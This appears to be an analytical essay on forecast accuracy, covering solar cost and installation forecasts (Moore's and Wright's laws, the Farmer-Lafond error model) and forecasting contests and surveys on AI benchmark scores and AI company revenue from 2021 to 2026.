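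The reply justifies some of the gap between the policy scenarios and the outcome, but not the projections of flat installation alongside falling costs, or the misses in the agency's actual forecasts. Lopez and colleagues did find the Outlook's projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Energy demand changes slowly, so a method that stays close to the present suits it. The same reports also erred on the high side by overestimating carbon capture, as Sven Teske found in the University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review*.

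### Moore's law and Wright's law

A statistical forecast of solar costs extends the past rate of improvement and uses past errors to set the width of its prediction interval. It requires no assumptions about policy. There are two common versions.

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. As a general forecasting method, it means that a technology's cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

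$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

where *p*₀ is the cost at the start, *t* is the time in years and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls. For solar modules (complete panels), *μ* was about −0.10 from 1980 to 2013, a fall of almost 10% a year.

Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience instead of time. Cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output *x*:

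$$p = p_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

The fall per doubling is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, so 20% per doubling means *b* is about 0.32. The percentage fall from the 100th unit to the 200th is the same as from the 50,000th to the 100,000th.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast while output grows at a steady exponential rate, because each doubling of output takes the same time. This makes it hard to tell from past data which law is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), by Lafond and colleagues, compared the two laws' forecast errors across many technologies. In the vast majority of cases, the errors were in the same direction and of similar size. The forecasts differ when the growth of output changes, because a year with less production means a smaller cost reduction under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

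Neither law directly predicts how many panels people will install, which was the IEA's question. Estimating that from costs also requires assumptions about demand, grids and policy. But a cost forecast would have been a useful check on the IEA's scenarios, because it would have shown that installation could stay flat only if buyers ignored ever cheaper panels.

### How the error grows with the forecast horizon

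A trend line by itself gives one number and no indication of how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be and tested the answer on past data. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the log cost moves by the usual amount *μ* plus a random shock *n*, whose standard deviation is *K*. Shocks are permanent, so if a silicon shortage makes modules more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. An analyst using an ordinary regression line would instead expect the price to return to the old line.

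To forecast, one takes the average yearly change over the past *m* years and extends it from the latest price. The error has two sources. New shocks accumulate over the forecast horizon *τ*, and since they are independent their variances add up to *K*²*τ*. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. It is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*, and extending it for *τ* years multiplies that by *τ*². Together,

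$$\text{variance of the forecast error} \approx K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The variance grows in proportion to the sum of two terms. The first is the horizon, and the second is the horizon squared divided by *m*, the number of past years used. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the past record used. For longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty is about the trend itself. The full formula also corrects for having to estimate *K*, but this correction is small unless *m* is small.

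For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10, a *K* of 0.15 and a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the standard deviation in log cost is *K* times the square root of *t* + *t*²/33. At two years, that is 0.15 × √2.12, or 0.22, which is a factor of 1.24 above or below the forecast. At ten years, it is 0.15 × √13.0, or 0.54, which is a factor of 1.72.

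Real errors turned out to be larger than this, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a term for the correlation between successive years, which widens the factors to 1.30 and 2.07:

| Forecast horizon | Median price per watt | One standard deviation, independent years | One standard deviation, correlated years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $0.67 | $0.54 to $0.84 | $0.52 to $0.87 |
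| 10 years | $0.30 | $0.18 to $0.52 | $0.15 to $0.62 |

The ten-year interval is much wider than the two-year interval, but the direction of change is more certain. Allowing for correlation between years, the chance that modules cost more than at the start is about 22% after two years and 8% after ten. The expected two-year fall (0.20 in log cost) is smaller than one standard deviation (0.26), so a forecast that follows the trend may easily do no better than one that assumes no change. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24, so their expected two-year fall was more than twice the standard deviation, even allowing for correlation. When a technology improves that fast, ignoring the trend is a serious mistake even in a short-term forecast.

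Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from polystyrene to DNA sequencing, each up to 20 years ahead and based on just five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Without its correlation term, though, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. Using more years of data improved the forecasts, which suggests that trends were fairly stable despite some structural breaks. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than predicted.

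The test probably understates the risk of trusting a trend somewhat, because it excludes technologies that failed to improve. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not shown a statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to exclude. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger random shocks, so a forecast interval based on a slow technology will be too narrow for a fast one.

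### Later evidence on costs

Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied these methods to the cost of a whole energy system. They forecast costs for solar, wind, batteries and the electrolysers that make hydrogen, under three scenarios for how fast the world deploys them. In the fastest scenario, recent exponential growth continues for about another decade. They concluded that this scenario would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping a fossil-fuel system, even without counting climate damage, because faster deployment makes the technologies cheaper sooner.

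In 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020, all from large models of the economy and energy system, the average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Extending the long-run trend of about 10% a year would also have underestimated the fall, but by much less.

Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues had found something similar in 2021, when *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* compared past forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies. Experts had made some of the forecasts, and others were calculated from Moore's and Wright's laws. The ranges calculated from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. Nearly all the forecasts of both kinds still underestimated progress.

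More recent costs fit the same pattern. IRENA found that the cost of installing large solar projects fell in 2025 for the 15th year, to 88% below its 2010 level (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*). That is an average fall of about 13% a year. A steady drift of −0.10 would have given a total fall of 78%, leaving costs nearly twice as high as they really were. With Farmer and Lafond's solar figures and correlated years, one standard deviation over 15 years is a factor of about 2.6, so this error is well within the expected range. The check is only a rough one, because Farmer and Lafond's figures are for modules, while IRENA's also cover the projects' other equipment and labour. It is also only a loose check on Way and colleagues' forecasts, which depend on how much the world installs.

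### The fall in installation in 2026

The IEA now expects the world to add 547 GW of solar in 2026, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025 (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026). The agency calls this the first fall in more than a decade, but the research firm GlobalData dates the previous fall to 2018 (Power Technology, *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time*, 2026). At 547 GW, the world would still add far more solar than in any year before 2024.

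Most of the fall is in China, where BloombergNEF expects additions of 243 GW after 383 GW in 2025. A reform there requires developers to sell their power at market prices through competitive auctions instead of receiving fixed payments. Solar farms also all produce at midday, and several large markets now have more midday power than the grid can use, which lowers its price. In August, BloombergNEF's global forecast was 649 GW. It cut that to 556 GW on November 30, its third reduction of the year, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). If the new figure is right, BloombergNEF's forecast was 17% too high with four months of the year left, after years in which its forecasts had been too low.

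Extending the trend would have been worse still. IRENA counted 452 GW of additions in 2024 and 511 GW in 2025, and the same percentage increase again would give 578 GW for 2026. If IRENA's figure instead falls by the 14% that the IEA expects, it will be about 440 GW, making the trend forecast 31% too high and a no-change forecast 16% too high. According to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, additions in the IEA's 2025 Outlook average 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035. That nearly flat forecast looks quite good so far, but it has been tested for only one year, and similar forecasts failed for two decades.

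Total capacity is still growing, but more slowly. IRENA's figures imply growth of 27% in 2025, which is a doubling time of 2.9 years. Adding 440 GW in 2026 would mean growth of 18% and a doubling time of 4.1 years. Moore's law still gives the same yearly fall in cost, but under Wright's law, with a reduction of 20–25% per doubling, the yearly fall slows from about 7–9% to 5–7%. If installation stays flat for several years, the two laws will give clearly different forecasts, and the results may finally show which works better for solar.

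The slowdown is a bigger problem for forecasts of installation. Way and colleagues' fast scenario depends on exponential growth continuing into the 2030s. Lopez and colleagues expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s. The IEA now predicts 632 GW for 2030 and BloombergNEF 658 GW. Both have a history of forecasting too low, but scaling their numbers up to correct for it could make them less accurate. The IEA had already lowered its 2025–30 forecast in October 2025, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported, and anyone who raised that forecast to offset the agency's usual pessimism would have moved further from what has happened since. A past bias is a good reason to check whether a forecaster is still leaving out the same thing, which for the IEA was the effect of falling costs on demand.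 The pricing reform and the midday surplus are specific causes that did not exist on this scale in 2010, and they make a slowdown much more believable now than flat installation was then.

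## Forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022 on AI test scores

In a contest in August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict AI systems' best scores on four benchmarks. They had far less data than solar forecasters, who could consult decades of prices and installations, and one of the benchmarks was only five months old. By June 2022, two of the four results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Forecasters in several larger contests and surveys also underestimated AI test scores, though some of the same forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies.

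### The first year of Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. They predicted the highest score that anyone would report on each of four benchmarks by June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, the set of high school competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects from high school to professional level. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what happens in videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well it classifies images altered to cause mistakes.

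| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four results were independent, well-judged 90% intervals would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. The results were not fully independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU.

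In 2021, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the benchmark, had expected slower progress and found the 2025 figure surprising. Less than a year later, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, close to the forecast for 2025.

Google published that result on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the answer would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The longer-range forecasts would still have been too low, because the best score a year later was 69.6% and forecasters in 2021 had predicted 21%.

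Weak incentives might explain some of the error. With 60 to 70 participants, the prize money came to about $20 per person for each yearly forecast. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Its members could enter any distribution, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50% by 2026. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he cites the MATH result as one reason for moving his median date for advanced AI forward to about 2050.

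A better forecast in 2021 would have started from the base rate of improvement on new benchmarks. Few people had yet tried to do well on MATH, and scores on a new test can rise quickly once people try. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Forecasters could not have known that MATH would follow the same path, but this precedent justified a much wider interval.

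### A successful revision

In July 2022 Steinhardt made a public forecast for the following June, after an hour's discussion with members of the research group. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, sets out the reasoning for MATH:

- Continuing at the pace since March 2021, about 2.9 percentage points a month, would give 85%.
- Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first leap. At 60% of the earlier pace, the score would be 71%.
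- A list of likely improvements, such as choosing better among a model's many attempted solutions, suggested a gain of about 21 points, which also gave 71%.
- Judging by how often laboratories published major language models and mathematics papers, there was a 12% chance of no significant progress.

Steinhardt's initial median was 71%. Metaculus forecasters had a median of 74%, so he raised his to 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The actual score was 69.6%.

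Steinhardt's forecast was closer than a straight-line extrapolation mostly because it allowed for a slowdown. Progress was about 55% as fast as before, very close to his guess of 60%. Extrapolating in log-odds, usually the better scale for percentages, would have given 88%, even further from the result than the straight line. The trend was based on only two scores with a huge jump between them, which is too little evidence for extrapolation on any scale.

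Steinhardt expected less of a slowdown on MMLU because researchers had been working on it for longer and its scores had risen more steadily. Existing models also already made a higher score possible. Chinchilla had the best overall score, 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at science and mathematics, so using the better model in each area would have given about 74%. Steinhardt's median forecast was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

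| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt overall. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their range for the second year running. Their median MMLU forecast implied a gain of five points in a year, compared with about 14 at the recent pace, and was below the score already achievable by combining two existing models. They had updated their starting level but expected a sharp slowdown, for which there was little evidence in past MMLU scores. One forecaster sat out the question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

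The later forecasts for MATH were also too low. In mid-2022 the Metaculus median was 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025. Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), also on Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025. Hypermind's original forecast for mid-2025 was 52%. By May 2025, *MathArena* (2025) described MATH as largely saturated.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

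While Steinhardt was revising these forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute was running a broader contest. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks to humanity and nearer-term events that might be relevant to those risks. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the contest had four stages and rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

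By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
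| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better on all four outcomes, but how strongly this favours them over the other group depends on how independent the outcomes were. If they were fully independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four reflected the single fact that language models improved faster than expected, the odds would be only about 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The lower estimate is probably closer to the truth.

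Superforecasters began with even lower expectations. In their first round, they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they were answering, and many had apparently not heard of it. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning against underestimating progress. The AI experts may have done better at first partly because they already knew about Minerva.

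The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high school students. Competitors have an average of an hour and a half for each of its six problems, as Litt pointed out after the 2025 results. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both achieved gold-medal scores that year. OpenAI tested its model under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

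The tournament's Olympiad forecasts were nearly three years old by then, and participants could not change them after October 2022. Anyone still revising would have had strong new evidence. Shortly before the gold results, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. An undated copy of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows traders giving a 45% chance before the question resolved. The original forecasts were still much too low, but a contest that freezes forecasts measures only how well participants predict over the full period, not how well they revise.

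### Other results from the tournament

The same participants expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the industry captured only 0.01 million.

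Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts did in both AI and climate technology. This caution made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups had almost the same accuracy overall. Across all groups of participants, the most and least accurate were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which group to trust on a particular technology.

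Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or a trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast is still not sensible for AI scores. On MATH in late 2022, it would have meant predicting that the best score would stay at 50.3%.

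The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median removes much of the error when some people guess too high and others too low, but it helps little when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as they did on AI benchmarks.

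The tournament's main purpose was to examine disagreements about long-run dangers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Accuracy on the resolved questions had a correlation close to zero with each of the long-run risk estimates, so it did not show whose views to trust. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, had argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

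### The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022

An earlier group of experts had done surprisingly well. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared their median dates with events. Six of the dates were too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would have done it by then.

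The survey looks less impressive when its answers are scored as probabilities. By February 2023 AI had reached about ten of the milestones, where the experts' answers implied roughly nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance. Still, the score would have been worse if every forecast date had been 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), so the experts had no obvious bias toward dates that were too early or too late.

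These scores depend on some debatable judgements. Changing the verdict on two milestones raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The survey asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Angry Birds may well have been feasible by 2023 without any laboratory making a serious attempt.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different respondents. This time, according to Alexander, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened when the experts answered. For example, a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027.

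That might have been confusion, since few people expect a survey to ask about things that have already happened. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided it met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The 2016 group had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay, but the 2022 group moved the date to 2025.

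Alexander suggests that respondents were partly choosing a distance from the present that sounded reasonable, such as five to ten years for something moderately hard, whatever the year. This habit can produce an excellent forecast in 2016 and a terrible one in 2022. If respondents had answered purely in this way, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, and if they had stuck to their original dates, the dates would not have moved at all. The median change was three years, exactly halfway.

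### Test scores compared with other measures of AI

The Metaculus AI progress tournament, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, asked about much more than benchmarks. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' market values, though chance could explain that error.

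Prieto doubts that the measures other than test scores are good enough to support the obvious interpretation, that AI was improving faster on tests than its effects were spreading through the world. One set of questions concerned the 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT or soon after it, so they provide little evidence about what happened next.

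About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. That is a low standard, and the forecasts' average score was well below the average for similar questions across Metaculus. Forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead. The number of forecasters on a question made no measurable difference to accuracy, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

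### Forecasters, questions or period

The forecasters were partly at fault. Steinhardt had access to the same public evidence as Hypermind's participants in July 2022, and his forecast for MMLU was much better. AI experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. *Language models surprised us* concludes that machine-learning researchers were getting better at predicting these benchmarks. But expertise alone was not enough, because the respondents to Grace's 2022 survey were machine-learning researchers too. They gave quick answers to a long list of questions, whereas Steinhardt worked through past progress and the likely sources of improvement. That effort probably mattered as much as knowledge of the field, although Samotsvety's skilled and well-paid forecasters were still badly wrong about MATH.

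The benchmark questions also left more room for scores to exceed forecasts than to fall short of them. Each one asked for the best score anyone had reported, which can only rise. With MATH at 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Forecasters can allow for this by extending the upper end of their distributions, but Hypermind's software made that difficult. The question format doesn't explain every error, since the result for adversarial CIFAR-10 was lower than predicted.

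Faster progress in language models around 2022 does not seem enough to explain why forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks. The timing offers some support for that explanation, since an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021 had found weak signs of the opposite error. But a sudden event that nobody could have foreseen should have hurt the 2016 and 2022 surveys alike, and ChatGPT's release was among the events that made the 2016 survey look good and the 2022 survey look bad. The later group had six more years of evidence and still dated several of the same milestones less accurately.

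The change of pace therefore revealed that many respondents had already been relying on an outdated picture of what AI could do. Their answers about poker show this most clearly, because they could have answered that question correctly without predicting any future progress. Grace could have separated errors about AI's current abilities from errors about how fast it would improve by first asking which milestones AI had already reached. Respondents who got those wrong needed to revise their estimate of AI's current level before anyone could learn much from their views on the rate of progress.

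## A survey forecasting 2025, and its misses on revenue and biological risk

Many respondents to Grace's 2022 survey apparently did not know what AI could already do. The AI Digest reduced this problem in its survey about 2025 by telling people the best score so far on each benchmark before asking for their forecasts. The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons, which it did within the year.

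### Who took part, and how they did on benchmarks

The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to the AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. The organisers recruited mainly through X and their own newsletter, so respondents were unusually interested in AI. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in the field, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

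| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

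RE-Bench gives a system 0 for leaving the starting code as it was and 1 for matching a strong human solution.

All five median forecasts were for a large improvement, and a forecast of no change would have been less accurate on every benchmark. Respondents who explained their forecasts often cited recent rates of improvement or the effort companies were putting into particular benchmarks. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as everyone else, so expecting it soon does not seem to have made forecasts more accurate.

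Some of the accuracy may be luck. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the best possible scores on the seven problems.

### Forecasts before and after o3

On December 20, 2024, three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. About a third of the participants had already submitted their forecasts, going by the counts in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

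The median FrontierMath forecast before the announcement was around 10%, roughly 30 points too low, and o3 passed it a year early. After the announcement, the median was around 50%, about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% almost matches the result only because it mixes a group that guessed too low with one that guessed too high.

The later group's error came mostly from a starting score that was too high. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, but the question was resolved using Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored only 18.7%. Going from 24% to 50% is a gain of about 1.15 in log-odds. The same gain from 18.7% leads to 42%, very close to the result, so these respondents were nearly right about how much AI would improve during 2025.

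After o3, forecasters therefore needed to raise their estimate of the current level a lot but barely change their estimate of the rate of progress. On Epoch AI's figures, o3 added 2.4 to the log-odds almost at once, while all the models of the following year added only another 1.1. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% and considered 75% reasonable, and later attributed the mistake partly to reading too much into o3.

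### Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified

The median forecast for Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI infers two main causes from the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

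The starting score was also wrong. The AI Digest told respondents that the best result was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. The same gain from 45% would have given 71%, removing a little under half of the error. The rest came from underestimating the pace of progress. The final score is also based on a small number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 that Anthropic had set up, according to Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence.

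The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 88%, seven points above the actual 80.9%. Some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3 and argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. But the AI Digest did not count that score, because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best score it did count at the end of December 2024 was 62%. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 in log-odds, and the same gain from 62% gives 83%, which is close to the actual score. The higher starting point can't be the whole explanation, since other respondents started from 55%. Faulty questions do not seem to have capped the score at 80% either, because the many models that Epoch AI has tested have together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model solved that many.

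### How the revenue forecast went wrong

The median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low because its starting figure was outdated and it assumed too little growth. The AI Digest had calculated the starting figure of $4.7 billion by adding OpenAI's $3.6 billion in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. By December, OpenAI alone had reached about $5.5 billion, which brought the true total to about $6.4 billion.

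In their explanations, many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The table shows the revenue that different growth rates would have produced from each starting figure.

| Growth during 2025 | From $4.7 billion | From $6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $9.4 billion | $12.8 billion |
| 3-fold | $14.1 billion | $19.2 billion |
| 3.4-fold (implied by the median forecast) | $16 billion | $21.8 billion |
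| 4.75-fold (actual) | $22.3 billion | $30.4 billion |

Correcting either the starting figure or the growth rate alone would have raised the median forecast to about $22 billion. A forecaster who tripled the true starting figure would still have been $11 billion short.

Respondents could have corrected much of this error using figures printed in the question. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a rate of about 3.4-fold a year. Four more months at that rate gives $5.4 billion for December 2024, almost exactly the true number, and another year gives about $18 billion. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in 15 months, and the same growth rate would take it to about $6 billion. Extending each company's trend from its latest figure gives a total of roughly $25 billion, which is still too low but much closer than $16 billion.

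The question also included OpenAI's revenue projection of $11.6 billion for 2025. To reach that total by growing steadily from $5.4 billion annualised at the start of the year, OpenAI would have to finish near $21 billion annualised, which was more than the median forecast for all three companies combined. The companies' projections turned out to be cautious, although there was some reason to discount OpenAI's, since start-ups have an incentive to give investors optimistic figures. Palazzolo and Efrati observed in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that by the middle of 2025 Anthropic was on course to pass its own base case easily.

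Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, which is much lower for a fast-growing company. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, and the other 22 were vague. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, did misread the question and forecast $17 billion, but later concluded that this figure had probably come from multiplying the supplied starting figure. If so, the misreading made no difference.

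Survey respondents also couldn't update their forecasts after January. The same revenue question ran on Metaculus until the end of 2025 as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), and the 13 forecasters there could revise their estimates as new figures came out. An undated copy of the Metaculus question shows an estimate of $29.8 billion.

### Revenue forecasts for 2026

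In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the three companies' revenue would reach $110 billion at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between $60 billion and $300 billion. Cotra described this as growth of about fivefold, which would have given about $150 billion, but the forecast is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

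The two companies' combined annualized revenue passed $100 billion in July. Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of that month, and OpenAI was above $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Estimates varied, and Axios (2026) cited one of about $120 billion for the two companies in late July. Even AI 2027, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, put the largest company's annualized revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026.

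By August, a trend forecaster had several growth rates to choose from. You and Bye calculate that combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that the first months of 2026 implied 7.5-fold growth for the year. Starting from $30 billion, those rates give year-end totals of $93 billion, $141 billion and $225 billion. Extrapolating each company's revenue separately, at the early-2026 rates in Epoch AI's data (tenfold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI), gives about $160 billion. This method also correctly predicted that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the middle of the year.

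You and Bye saw reasons for caution about the fastest rate. Revenue had nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again. They also suggested that coding agents had become good enough to attract a burst of new customers around the end of 2025, as ChatGPT had earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT's launch, then only threefold in 2024. A forecaster following this precedent could have started from $105 billion at the end of July and assumed OpenAI's 2024 growth rate for the remaining five months. That gives about $170 billion, well below the $225 billion from extending the trend.

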